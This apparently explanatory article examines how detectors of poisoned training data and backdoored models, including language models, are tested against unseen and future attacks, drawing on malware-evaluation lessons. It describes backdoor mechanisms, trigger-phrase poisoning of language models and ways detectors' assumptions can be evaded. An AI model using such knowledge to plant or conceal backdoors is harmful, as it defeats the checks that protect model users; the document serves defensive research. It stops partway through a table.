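# Testing Data Poisoning and Backdoor Detectors Against Future Attacks

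## Poisoning, backdoors and what counts as an unseen attack

Data poisoning means changing a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. The first known case dates from 2006 and targeted a system that generated signatures of computer worms, according to the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025). Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, which its owner will usually notice. A backdoor (or trojan) is harder to spot because it is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern, phrase or feature that the attacker chose. The model works normally on all other inputs, so ordinary accuracy tests miss the backdoor.

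Researchers have built many detectors of poisoned data and backdoored models, and they often report that a detector generalizes to unseen attacks. But "unseen" can mean different things, and the value of the claim depends on which meaning they tested.

### Two backdoors and the terms that describe them

*BadNets* (2017), which NIST lists as the first backdoor poisoning attack, used a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as one of its triggers. The researchers added the square to training pictures of stop signs and changed the labels to "speed limit". The trained model misclassified more than 90% of stop signs with the trigger. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

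In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that included poisoned documents. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

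The poison rate is the share of training samples that the attacker has altered or added. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). Papers on image classifiers mostly use rates of 1% or 5%. Some attacks poison only one class, so the rate within that class can be far higher than the overall rate. For example, if an attacker poisons every image of one class in CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 equal classes, the overall rate is only 1%.

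The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoored model does what the attacker wants. In the traffic sign example, it is the share of marked stop signs that the model classifies as speed limit signs. In another experiment by Souly and colleagues, it was the share of triggered prompts after which the model switched from English to German. Attackers want a high success rate with no change in accuracy on clean inputs.

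The stop-sign attack is a dirty-label attack, because the attacker also gives the altered pictures a wrong label. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) found such pictures easily, because they look odd to anyone who checks. In a clean-label attack the labels stay correct. Adding the usual trigger to pictures that already belong to the target class isn't enough, since the model can classify those pictures from their normal content without learning the trigger. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples, but NIST considers them more realistic, because many attackers cannot set labels. With malware, for example, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, and antivirus tools then supply the label.

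### What a detector judges

A detector can judge training samples, finished models or inputs at run time.

Detectors of poisoned training samples look for individual items to remove before the final training run. Two recent examples are *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), for image datasets, and *GradSentry* (2026), for language model fine-tuning data. These detectors need access to the training data, and they cannot catch an attack that edits the model's parameters directly, because it leaves no poisoned samples.

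Detectors of backdoored models classify each model as a whole, often without access to its training data. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the US intelligence community's research agency focused its TrojAI programme on whole models because many organizations get their models from outside suppliers and can't inspect how they were trained.

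Run-time detectors check each input as it arrives. *SpecGuard* (2026), for instance, scores single queries to a language model while the model generates its answer. These detectors can catch a backdoor that earlier inspection missed, but they have to run for as long as the model is in use.

Two error measures apply to all three objects. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned items that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean items that it flags. Depending on the item, a false positive may mean one discarded picture, one refused query or one rejected model. For SCR, the reported averages are a true positive rate above 99.5% and a false positive rate below 2% on each of three image datasets. In a training set of 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned, the prevalence (the share of examined items that are poisoned) is 1%. A detector exactly at SCR's reported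 limits would flag about 498 poisoned images and 990 clean ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

Both rates also depend on the threshold at which the detector raises an alarm. Many papers therefore report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

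### The usual evaluation

Researchers testing a detector typically choose several published attacks and use each one to produce poisoned datasets or backdoored models. They train or tune the detector on some of the attacks and test it on the rest. Some detectors need no examples of attacks, but someone still has to choose their threshold and other settings.

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, which include both detectors and methods of removing backdoors. Most of the papers tested one to five attacks. The most common were BadNets and Blended, both from 2017. The most recent of the five most common attacks was SIG, which overlays faint stripes on images. Abad and colleagues date it to 2021, but its preprint, *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, appeared in February 2019.

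The tests of SCR were broader than most, covering twelve dirty-label and clean-label attacks. Yang, Huang and colleagues describe the detector as working "without requiring prior knowledge of the attacks", which is true in the sense that SCR receives no examples of the attacks and no information about which one to expect. But all twelve were already in the literature, and the design assumes that an attacker targets a single class.

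### Five degrees of novelty

It helps to distinguish five degrees to which an attack can be new to a detector, and one detector, MNTD, can illustrate all of them. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced MNTD in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*. It is a classifier that takes another model's outputs on ten chosen inputs and estimates whether that model has a backdoor. For each task, they trained it on 2,048 clean models and 2,048 backdoored ones. Every backdoor in training used either a small patch or a pattern blended over the whole input, and had one target class.

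| Degree of novelty | What is new | Test of MNTD | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| New samples of a known attack | Fresh items from the same attack and the same range of settings | More models with small patches or blended patterns | 0.89–1.00 |
| New settings of a known attack | For example the trigger's shape, the poison rate or the attacker's goal | Five larger trigger shapes; backdoors that shift every class to the next one | 0.89–1.00 |
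| Held-out attack family | A mechanism absent from the training data but already public | "Parameter attack", which alters a trained model directly | 0.99–1.00 |
| Future attack | An attack first made public after the detector was final | "Latent attack", which stays dormant until a user fine-tunes the model (disputable, see below) | 0.93–0.99 |
| Adaptive attack | An attack designed with knowledge of the detector | Attacker with full knowledge of MNTD | Plain version evaded; robust version 0.76–0.97 |

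Here, an attack family is a group of attacks that share a mechanism. Two attacks with different names can belong to the same family, in which case training a detector on one and testing it on the other shows at most whether it can handle new settings of a known mechanism.

MNTD's result on the held-out family is impressive but needs careful interpretation, because the backdoors may have been fairly similar to those used in training. The parameter attack inserts the backdoor in a new way, without touching the training data. However, MNTD examines only the finished model, and on the digit images the trigger was again a small square, within the range of sizes used to train the detector.

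By public dates, the latent attack was a held-out attack for MNTD rather than a future one. Its preprint, *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019), dates from May 2019, and the MNTD preprint dates from October 2019. Xu and colleagues stress that the attack appeared after they had first proposed their method and that they did not tailor the method to it. They may well have had a working detector before May, but public dates can't prove it. An attack is a future attack in the strict sense only if the detector was frozen, with a fixed date for its code, weights, threshold and settings, before the attack became public.

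The plain version of MNTD depends on the attacker not knowing the classifier's parameters and its ten inputs. When Xu and colleagues tested it against an adaptive attacker who knew both, the backdoored models always evaded detection, with almost no loss in accuracy or attack success rate. They then built a robust version that draws part of the detector at random, so that an attacker cannot know that part in advance. Its AUC averaged about 0.89 over nine test cases, under an attack that Xu and colleagues also designed.

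### Why success at one degree does not carry over to the next

A good score on new samples shows only that the detector has learned some difference between these backdoored items and these clean ones, and that difference can be incidental. *ArcGen* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) retrained MNTD on models of traffic signs and tested it on the BadNets attack. Its AUC was between 0.87 and 0.97 on the three network architectures used in training. On three other architectures, with the same attack, it was between 0.52 and 0.57, close to guessing. Xu and colleagues had reported 0.81 to 0.90 on unfamiliar architectures, but in a different task and with five architectures in training. Even for this modest degree of novelty, then, results depend heavily on the set-up.

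A new goal or a new family can remove the property that a detector relies on. Neural Cleanse, an older detector of backdoored models, relies on a shortcut from all classes to one target class. In Xu and colleagues' comparison on handwritten digits, its AUC was 0.92 against ordinary patches but 0.51 against backdoors that shift every class to the next one. It did no better than guessing against the parameter attack, yet its AUC was 0.95 against the latent attack, so a later attack is not always harder to detect. The five degrees rank tests by how much passing them can establish, and a detector may fail a weak test but pass a stronger one.

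A held-out attack family is a weaker test than a future attack because researchers choose which attacks to hold out, and they can choose only from those that already exist. A future attack may share the assumptions of existing ones, in which case the detector will probably do well, or it may come from someone who found the existing attacks too easy to detect.

Testing on future attacks also leaves a gap, because their inventors may never have heard of the detector. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) discuss a similar problem in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which covers inputs that fool a model at run time. Researchers have tuned existing attacks only against existing defences, so those attacks may fail against a new defence for reasons that a determined attacker could get around. The paper therefore describes resisting attacks that ignore the defence as "necessary but not sufficient".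 The same reasoning applies to backdoors. A future attack can also be adaptive if its inventor has read the paper on the detector, so a test should record whether it was.

### Unseen by the detector, known to its designer

The ArcGen paper also contains a clear example of the most common claim. Yang, Luo and colleagues trained their detector on models with random patch and blended triggers, then tested it on SIG, WaNet (which warps the image slightly) and BppAttack (which reduces its colour depth). The detector reached an AUC between 0.88 and 0.97 against SIG, depending on the architecture. The researchers accurately describe the three attacks as "unseen in the detector training phase", but the paper's review of earlier work explains how each one operates, and SIG had been public for more than six years.

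The attacks were absent from the detector's training data, but its designers knew about them. That knowledge can influence a detector even if no example of the attacks enters the training set. A designer who has read about image-warping triggers will avoid features that warping would obviously defeat. If a trial run on the held-out attack goes badly during development, the designer may change a layer, a threshold or the range of simulated triggers. The designer can also drop an idea that fails on well-known attacks and publish another that works. These are ordinary engineering steps, and none breaks the formal split between training and test attacks. Nothing in the ArcGen paper indicates that the detector's designers did any of this with the three attacks, but readers could not tell from the reported scores whether they had.

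In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) describe the general form of this problem. They define test snooping as any use of the test set before the final evaluation, including preparatory work to find useful features. Strictly separating the data prevents the obvious cases, but they argue that it doesn't help with well-known public datasets, because methods developed on such data "implicitly leverage knowledge from the test data". They recommend adding experiments on more recent data. For backdoor detectors, the equivalent of a well-known dataset is a well-known attack, and BadNets, Blended and SIG are among the best known.

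Tests on held-out attacks are still worth running because they rule out a common weakness, which is that a detector recognizes only the attacks it has examples of. But they can't show how well the detector would have done if its designers hadn't known about the attacks either. Testing that requires attacks developed after the detector was frozen.

This also limits what designers can claim after updating a detector. Xu and colleagues point out that if a future backdoor does not fit the general form they trained on, a defender can widen that form to include it. That is sensible maintenance, but it produces a new detector with a new date, and its designers already knew about the attack that prompted the update.

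## What detectors assume about attacks, and the limits this sets

A detector can catch an attack its designers never imagined if that attack shares some property with the attacks they had in mind. The first step of a test is to write that property down. Papers don't always state it, so testers often have to work it out from the detector's algorithm.

### Poisoned samples that stand apart from clean ones

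Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed one of the first detectors of poisoned training samples. It works as follows:

1. Train a network on the whole training set, including any poisoned samples.
2. For each class, record the activations of a late layer for every sample. This gives one vector per sample, called its representation. Subtract the class average from each vector.
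3. Compute the top singular vector of these centred representations, which is the direction in which they vary most.
4. Project each centred representation onto that direction and square the result. This is the sample's score.
5. Remove the samples with the highest scores from every class, then train a new network on the rest.

The user must supply an upper bound on the number of poisoned samples, and the algorithm removes 1.5 times that many from each class. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 5,000 training images each. With a bound of 250, the algorithm discards 375 images per class, or 3,750 in total, of which at least 3,500 are clean. It would discard just as many if nothing were poisoned, because it ranks samples by how suspicious they look and doesn't test whether the dataset contains an attack.

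The method works because a network learns to amplify whatever helps it classify, and a trigger very reliably predicts the attacker's label. Tran and colleagues prove a condition under which the amplified signal is strong enough to detect. Let ε be the poisoned share of a class, below one half, and suppose that neither the clean nor the poisoned representations have a variance above σ² in any direction. If the squared distance between the two groups' means is at least 6σ²/ε, some threshold on the projection misclassifies less than a fraction ε of each group. At a poisoned share of 5% the means must be about 11σ apart to meet this condition, and at 1% about 24σ. The condition is sufficient, not necessary, but it shows why smaller poisoned shares are harder to detect.

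In one of the harder tests on CIFAR-10, the removal step missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, but the attack success rate still fell from 74% to 2%. The researchers also merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class to see whether more variety among the clean images would hide the poison, and the method still worked.

A future attack would violate the assumption if its poisoned samples had representations close to those of clean samples in the target class. Such an attack appeared within a year, in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), where the detector found no poisoned images in most of the class pairs tested. The proof also doesn't cover attacks that poison most of a class, because the poisoned samples then dominate the average that the algorithm subtracts. Researchers still use the detector's design, for example on models of program code in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor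 Detection* (2025).

### Triggers that are unusually small

Neural Cleanse checks a trained model for backdoors using only the model and some correctly labelled clean inputs. Wang, Yao and colleagues explain in *Neural Cleanse* that a backdoor creates a shortcut, so a small change to any input can move it into the target class. Moving inputs into any other class should take a much larger change.

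The detector treats each label in turn as a possible target. It searches for a mask and a pattern that make the model classify more than 99% of clean images as that label. The mask has a value m between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the altered pixel is (1 − m) × original + m × pattern. The search minimizes the classification error plus a penalty on the trigger's size, measured as the sum of the mask values.

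The detector then looks for a label whose smallest trigger is an outlier. In an invented example, a model has ten labels with trigger sizes of 100, 96, 104, 98, 102, 99, 101, 97, 103 and 30. The median size is 99.5, and the median distance from it, called the median absolute deviation, is 2.5. Multiplying this deviation by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation and gives 3.7065. The last label is 69.5 below the median, so its score is 69.5 / 3.7065, or about 18.8. The cutoff is 2 and no other label scores above 1.3, so the detector reports a backdoor that targets the last label.

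Now suppose the trigger covers the whole image and no small part of it activates the backdoor. The smallest trigger for the target label might then have a size of 95, which gives a score of 1.2, so the model passes. In this example, any size above about 92 would pass.

The detector can still catch a backdoor with a large trigger, because it searches for the smallest trigger that works, which may not be the one the attacker used. In one face-recognition model, the original trigger had a size of 3,481, but the detector found one of size 311 and flagged the model. In a traffic-sign model, however, Wang and colleagues found that the detector missed square triggers larger than 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image.

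The outlier test also assumes that most labels have no backdoor. If five of the ten invented labels had triggers of size 30 and the other five kept sizes of 100, 96, 104, 98 and 102, the median would drop to 63 and each backdoored label would score only 0.67. In the traffic-sign model, the test became unreliable once more than eight of the 43 labels had backdoors. The search still found smaller triggers for those labels, so the problem was in the comparison between labels.

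Future attacks could therefore escape detection by targeting many labels, or by using triggers that have no small part that works on its own or that aren't a fixed pattern of pixels. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) reports that existing methods of this type fail on models whose trigger is a change of image style.

### Backdoors that resemble simulated ones

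MNTD, which classifies whole models, learns to recognize backdoors from example models that its designers train. Xu and colleagues start with a small clean dataset, 2% of the original training data in most of their tests. They train clean models on it, varying only the random starting weights. For each backdoored model, they randomly choose a trigger, a target label and a poison rate between 5% and 50%.

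They then feed the ten inputs, which start out random, into every model and join the outputs into one vector. For a task with ten classes, the vector has 100 numbers. A small neural network learns to separate the vectors of clean and backdoored models, and training adjusts the ten inputs at the same time to make the two kinds easier to tell apart. For handwritten digits, preparation takes about 14 hours on one graphics card, after which checking a model takes under three milliseconds. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2020) similarly probes models with learned inputs.

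Xu and colleagues describe MNTD as making "no assumption on the attack strategy", and the user doesn't have to name an attack. But its simulated triggers for images all come from one formula, which mixes a fixed pattern into a fixed region with some degree of transparency. Every such trigger also fits the mask-and-pattern formula of Neural Cleanse, so the two detectors rely on much the same assumptions about triggers.

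MNTD achieved high AUCs on unseen attacks, but in all of those tests, from the larger trigger shapes to the latent attack, the trigger was a fixed pattern in a fixed place. The results are good evidence that MNTD can detect such patterns when they are inserted in new ways, but they are little evidence of whether it can detect triggers that depend on the content of the image, such as triggers that warp it.

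The researchers also trained a version of MNTD on clean models only, which removes the assumption about triggers. Its AUC was no better than 0.5 against the parameter attack, which the full version detected almost perfectly. The clean-only version did well on some other tasks, including electricity-meter data, but much of MNTD's performance comes from training on simulated backdoors.

A future attack would violate the assumption if the backdoored model's outputs on the ten inputs looked like a clean model's. This could happen if the backdoor changed the model's behaviour only on inputs very different from those ten, or if its side effects resembled ordinary variation between clean models.

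### Samples that look wrong on their own

A newer approach uses a large pretrained model to judge training data. The model assesses one sample at a time, checking its quality or whether its parts fit together, and a filter removes the samples it marks as bad. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples, VDC and MFBD, which use models trained on images and text to find images that don't match their accompanying text. Such a judge needs no examples of attacks and no knowledge of the trigger. It should easily catch a picture of a stop sign labeled "speed limit".

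Some detectors assume that a poisoned sample looks wrong when examined alone. A future attack would violate this assumption if every sample were plausible and the harm came from a pattern across many of them. For instance, a certain phrase might appear slightly too often next to a certain kind of picture. Clean-label attacks already work with correct labels, so this is not a remote possibility. Li and colleagues write that "quality and malicious training influence are different targets".

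Li and colleagues' own detector, TraceGuard, compares samples across the whole dataset instead. They argue that a small set of poisoned samples must together strongly influence training for the attack to succeed, and that this influence should leave measurable traces, such as repeated phrases or images whose nearest neighbours have unrelated captions. Across 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned samples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The argument about influence is convincing, but it is a further assumption that the influence will leave these particular traces, and Li and colleagues call this an empirical prediction rather than a guarantee. Some adaptive attacks evaded the detector.

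A language model used as a judge may have been trained on papers about known attacks, so the date of a frozen detector has to account for the judge's training cutoff.

### Why every detector needs an assumption

All four designs can fail because they rely on assumptions about attacks. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a better detector would need assumptions too. They added computer-generated hats to pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on these pictures tended to classify other things as cats when they had a hat on. Nothing in such a dataset distinguishes a hat planted by an attacker from one a cat was wearing when it was photographed.

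They also found a trigger that nobody had planted. Adding a tennis ball to an image could make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball", whatever else the image showed. Reese and colleagues report the same phenomenon from the TrojAI programme, where they call it "natural trojans", and note that it makes the distinction between a flawed model and an attacked one less clear.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a backdoor is just another feature and detecting it is an ill-defined task. They support this with examples, not a formal impossibility proof. The examples are still hard to dispute, because whether the hat is a backdoor depends on who put it there and why, and the data don't record that.

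They do prove a result under the assumption they chose, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much a model's output on samples with that feature changes when the training set gains one more such sample. To estimate it, they use a linear formula that predicts a model's output from the list of samples it was trained on. Let n be the number of training samples, p the number of poisoned ones and e the bound on the formula's mean squared error. If the trigger's strength exceeds that of every other feature with p samples by more than 2Cp√e·n^(1/4), where C is a constant, the poisoned samples are the unique solution of an optimization problem. Solving that problem exactly is too slow in practice, so the working detector approximates the solution.

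Researchers can check this assumption when they know which samples are poisoned. In seven of eight test settings, estimated strength separated poisoned from clean samples with an AUC of at least 0.97. In the eighth, the AUC was 0.61 because the poison rate was so high that a model trained on a random half of the data had already learned the trigger fully, and more poisoned samples made no difference. With random subsets of 30%, the AUC rose to 0.99. The check showed that the assumption had failed and why, which a detection score alone would not have shown.

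### Backdoors that no efficient detector can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves much stronger results about a different attacker, a dishonest company that trains a model for a client. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

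One theorem covers detectors that can only query the model, as MNTD does. It assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. If it holds, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that such detectors can't distinguish from the original. Without the backdoor's secret key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. But the construction doesn't hide its extra components from someone who can inspect the weights.

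Another theorem covers detectors with full access, including to the weights and the training data, but under much narrower conditions. The network has a single hidden layer whose weights are drawn at random and stay fixed (random Fourier features), and certain problems about high-dimensional lattices must be hard to solve. The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The paper gives a similar result for another type of network with one hidden layer, under a different hardness assumption. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends this line of work to detectors with unlimited computing power, for networks whose first layer is a compressing matrix of random Gaussian weights.

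### When run-time detection is possible

These results concern a detector that has to judge a model without seeing a triggered input. A run-time detector has an advantage, because sooner or later the attacker must show it the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this situation as a game:

1. The attacker, who knows the detector, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function that labels each input 0 or 1. The function must belong to a fixed class, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.
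2. Chance picks the trigger, one input from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger but may differ from the original on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The detector receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, each with probability one half. It must say which.

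The outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class, a measure of its flexibility defined as the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. At best, a detector with unlimited computing power wins with probability 1 minus a quantity proportional to ε times the VC dimension, and never below one half. Reliable detection is possible exactly when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. If the VC dimension is 1,000, a backdoor active on one input in a million is detectable with an error on the order of 0.1%, while one active on one input in a thousand may not be reliably detectable.

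Rarer backdoors are easier to detect because of how the winning strategy works. The detector uses the function's answers on a few random inputs to predict what the answer to the suspicious input should be. It repeats this with fresh random inputs, takes a majority vote, and flags the suspicious input if the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer. A rare backdoor seldom affects the function's answers on random inputs, so the predictions stay close to the original function.

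The random choice of trigger is essential, because an attacker who knew the trigger before choosing the original function could make the original look unusual and the backdoored version look normal. In one example from the paper, the detector then does no better than random guessing, even though the VC dimension is only 1.

Limits on computing time also affect whether a detector can exist. Christiano and colleagues show that any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples also has an efficient detector. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient detector exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. Polynomial-size decision trees fall between these extremes and allow very fast detection when all inputs are equally likely.

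### What the theorems leave open

Testing detectors against practical attacks can still be useful despite these theorems. Goldwasser and colleagues write that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard cryptographic assumptions, but their proofs require an attacker who controls the training process. An attacker who can only add samples to a dataset has far less power. The researchers suggest that backdoors planted by data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, and cite spectral methods as the reason. Their proof for detectors that see the weights also doesn't cover ordinary deep networks, in which training changes every layer.

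Goldwasser and colleagues show that averaging a model's answers over noisy copies of an input can neutralize even an undetectable backdoor. This works if the trigger changes the input by less than a known amount and the true answers vary smoothly between similar inputs.

The encouraging results also have limits. A real attacker can choose the trigger, and large neural networks are so flexible that a bound based on VC dimension guarantees little for them.

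The theorems concern the best possible attacker or detector. In practice, an attacker only needs to fool the detectors that a particular defender runs, not every efficient algorithm. A detector that is far from the best possible may still catch most of the attacks people invent over the next two years, but whether it does has to be tested empirically.

### A claim that a test can refute

Answering that question requires a claim specific enough to be proven false, and "generalizes to unseen attacks" is too vague. The table lists five things to specify, using an invented detector similar to Spectral Signatures as the example.

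| Part of the claim | What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Object judged | Samples, models or inputs, and what the detector can access | Single images in a labelled training set, before the final training run |
| Attacker's powers | What the attacker can change, how much of it, and what they know | Can add 250 images with any label to a class of 5,000; cannot change the training code; does not know the detector |
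| Assumption | The property an attack must have, in measurable form | In the chosen layer, the means of poisoned and clean images are at least 12 standard deviations apart |
| False positive budget | The largest acceptable share of clean items flagged | 1% of clean images, including in datasets without poison |
| Period covered | The freeze date and the dates between which the test attacks became public | Frozen on 31 December 2026; attacks first published in 2027 |

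The claim might then be that, within this budget, the detector flags at least 90% of the poisoned images from each attack.

Detectors can be compared fairly only if they judge the same kind of object, such as training data or a trained model. A detector that needs the training data can't replace one that works without it, however good its scores. Of the 183 defence papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60% cover defences applied to a model after training, and about a third cover defences that intervene during training.

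The false positive budget needs care because the false positive rate depends on more than the cutoff. Neural Cleanse flags a label whose trigger size is more than two adjusted deviations below the median. If the sizes for clean labels followed a normal distribution, about one in five clean models with ten labels would have at least one label flagged by chance, and the share would be higher with more labels.

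The assumption is the part most open to abuse, since designers could excuse any failure by saying that the attack violated it. To help prevent this, testers should measure whether an attack satisfies the assumption without using the detector's verdict, which they can do because they know which items are poisoned. They should also report the detection rate for all attacks within the stated powers, as well as for those that satisfy the assumption. If a detector catches every attack that satisfies the assumption but only half of all attacks, its designers have described its limits correctly, but its users are still exposed to the other half.

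## What malware research found about dates and class ratios

Malware researchers have already tested detectors on attacks that appeared after a fixed date, and they had far more attacks to test on than backdoor researchers do. Their results are probably the best guide to how much such a test can change a detector's score.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argued that two experimental flaws had inflated the scores reported for machine-learning detectors of Android malware. Those F1 scores, as high as 0.99, had suggested that the problem was nearly solved. The first flaw, temporal bias, comes from the dates of the training and test samples. The second, spatial bias, comes from the ratio of malware to harmless apps, or goodware.

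The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged apps that are malware, with recall, also called the true positive rate. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

### Five years of Android apps

Pendlebury and colleagues used 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. An extended version under the same title, by Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), used 259,230 apps from January 2014 to December 2018, of which 26,387 were malware. The apps came from AndroZoo, a public archive that stores a date with each app. The researchers labeled them with VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus engines. They counted an app as goodware if no engine flagged it and as malware if at least four did.

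They left out the apps in between, about 9% of the archive. Arp and colleagues advise against removing uncertain cases from test data, because a detector in use has to deal with them too. Even the corrected scores may therefore be somewhat too high.

The researchers chose a malware share of about 10% for each month. This was a rough average of estimates of the real share, which ranged from 6% in one company's data to 16% in AndroZoo itself.

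Kan and colleagues tested two detectors. Drebin is a linear classifier that adds up weights for features such as the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls. DeepDrebin feeds the same features into a neural network. In the realistic test, both detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and then classified apps from 2015 to 2018 without being updated.

### How dates distort a score

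Most earlier papers used random splits, often ten-fold cross-validation. The researcher divides the data at random into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test set. This method is sound if future data will resemble past data, but malware changes over time and comes in families of closely related variants. A random split is likely to put at least one member of every family into the training set, including families that first appeared years after some of the test samples. A detector in use has no training examples of a new family when it first encounters one.

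New malware families only partly explain why classifiers do worse on later data. *AndroTruth* (2025) tested classifiers that sort malware into families, using the same families before and after the split date. The classifiers still did much worse than with random splits, although small training sets may account for part of the loss.

Test scores also become unreliable when goodware and malware come from different periods, which easily happens if a researcher takes them from separate collections. Android gains new system functions every year, so a detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones instead of malware from goodware. Pendlebury and colleagues expected this to inflate scores, and in their data Drebin scored 0.77 with mismatched periods and 0.58 with a proper split. But in the larger dataset, the mismatch lowered Drebin's score from 0.47 to 0.30 and hardly affected DeepDrebin's.

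Taking malware and goodware from different sources can also inflate a detector's results. Arp and colleagues trained Drebin on goodware from Google's app store and malware from Chinese stores, and it found 96% of the malware in the test set. When they took both classes from Google's store, it found 85%. The web address of Google's store was one of the five features that pointed most strongly to goodware in their experiment.

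### How class ratios distort a score

This example tests a hypothetical detector with 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate on 1,000 malicious apps and varying numbers of benign apps.

| Malware in the test set | Goodware apps | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 111 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 9,000 | 180 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 99,000 | 1,980 | 0.29 | 0.42 |

The same detector finds 800 of the 1,000 malicious apps in every row. With less goodware in the test, it raises fewer false alarms, so precision and F1 rise.

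Many papers on backdoor detectors report the AUC, which doesn't change with the class ratio because it depends only on the true and false positive rates. This makes it useful for comparing detectors, but a detector with an excellent AUC can still raise mostly false alarms, as SCR could at a prevalence of 1%.

Designers are free, however, to choose the ratio in the training data. Training on a higher share of malware makes a detector more likely to raise an alarm. When Kan and colleagues increased the share from about 10% to 95%, the number of malicious apps Drebin missed over the four test years fell from 13,251 to 5,878, but its false alarms rose from 3,201 to 48,891.

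### Three constraints and a score over time

Pendlebury and colleagues turned these observations into three constraints on an experiment:

1. **Training comes before testing.** For every training sample s and every test sample s′, time(s) < time(s′). Earlier researchers had already proposed this one.
2. **Both classes come from the same period.** The researcher divides the test period into slots of length Δ, such as months. For every goodware or malware sample s in the slot that starts at t, t ≤ time(s) < t + Δ. The training data should follow the same rule.
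3. **The test set has a realistic class ratio.** If δ is the share of malware in the test set and σ̂ is the estimated share in the real world, then δ ≈ σ̂.

They also proposed a way to summarize performance over time, the area under time, or AUT. Let f(k) be the detector's score in test slot k, counting only samples from that slot, and let N be the number of slots. Then

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2, with the sum running from k = 1 to N − 1.

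This is the area under the curve, computed with the trapezoidal rule and divided by the number of time intervals. The score f can be F1, precision, recall or any other metric that ranges from 0 to 1, and a perfect detector has an AUT of 1. Suppose a detector's F1 in four successive quarters is 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. The averages of neighbouring quarters are 0.7, 0.55 and 0.5, so the AUT is 1.75/3, or about 0.58.

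A detector with the same four scores in reverse order would also get 0.58, even though one detector is getting worse and the other better. AUT should therefore be reported with the individual scores or with AUTs for shorter periods. For Drebin, the AUT of F1 was 0.75 in the first three months of testing and 0.14 in the last three.

Each time slot must also contain enough apps to give stable scores. Pendlebury and colleagues aimed for at least 1,000 per slot, which in their data meant one-month slots.

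### What was left of the scores

In ten-fold cross-validation, Drebin had an F1 of 0.85 and DeepDrebin 0.84. When they were trained on data from 2014 and tested on the next 48 months, their AUTs were 0.50 and 0.49. Both experiments used about 10% malware, so the class ratio can't explain the difference.

The amount of training data could explain some of the gap between cross-validation and the realistic test, since cross-validation trained on 90% of five years of apps and the realistic test trained on a single year. But it can't explain why the same trained detector kept getting worse, with Drebin's AUT falling from 0.72 in the first test year to 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in each of the last two. Most of the loss came from missed malware. Over the four years, Drebin's AUT was 0.75 for precision and 0.39 for recall.

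Kan and colleagues also varied dates and ratios separately. The table below gives some of their F1 scores. These are not AUTs, so the last row doesn't have to match the figures above.

| Split | Malware in training and test sets | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Random | 10% | 0.85 | 0.84 |
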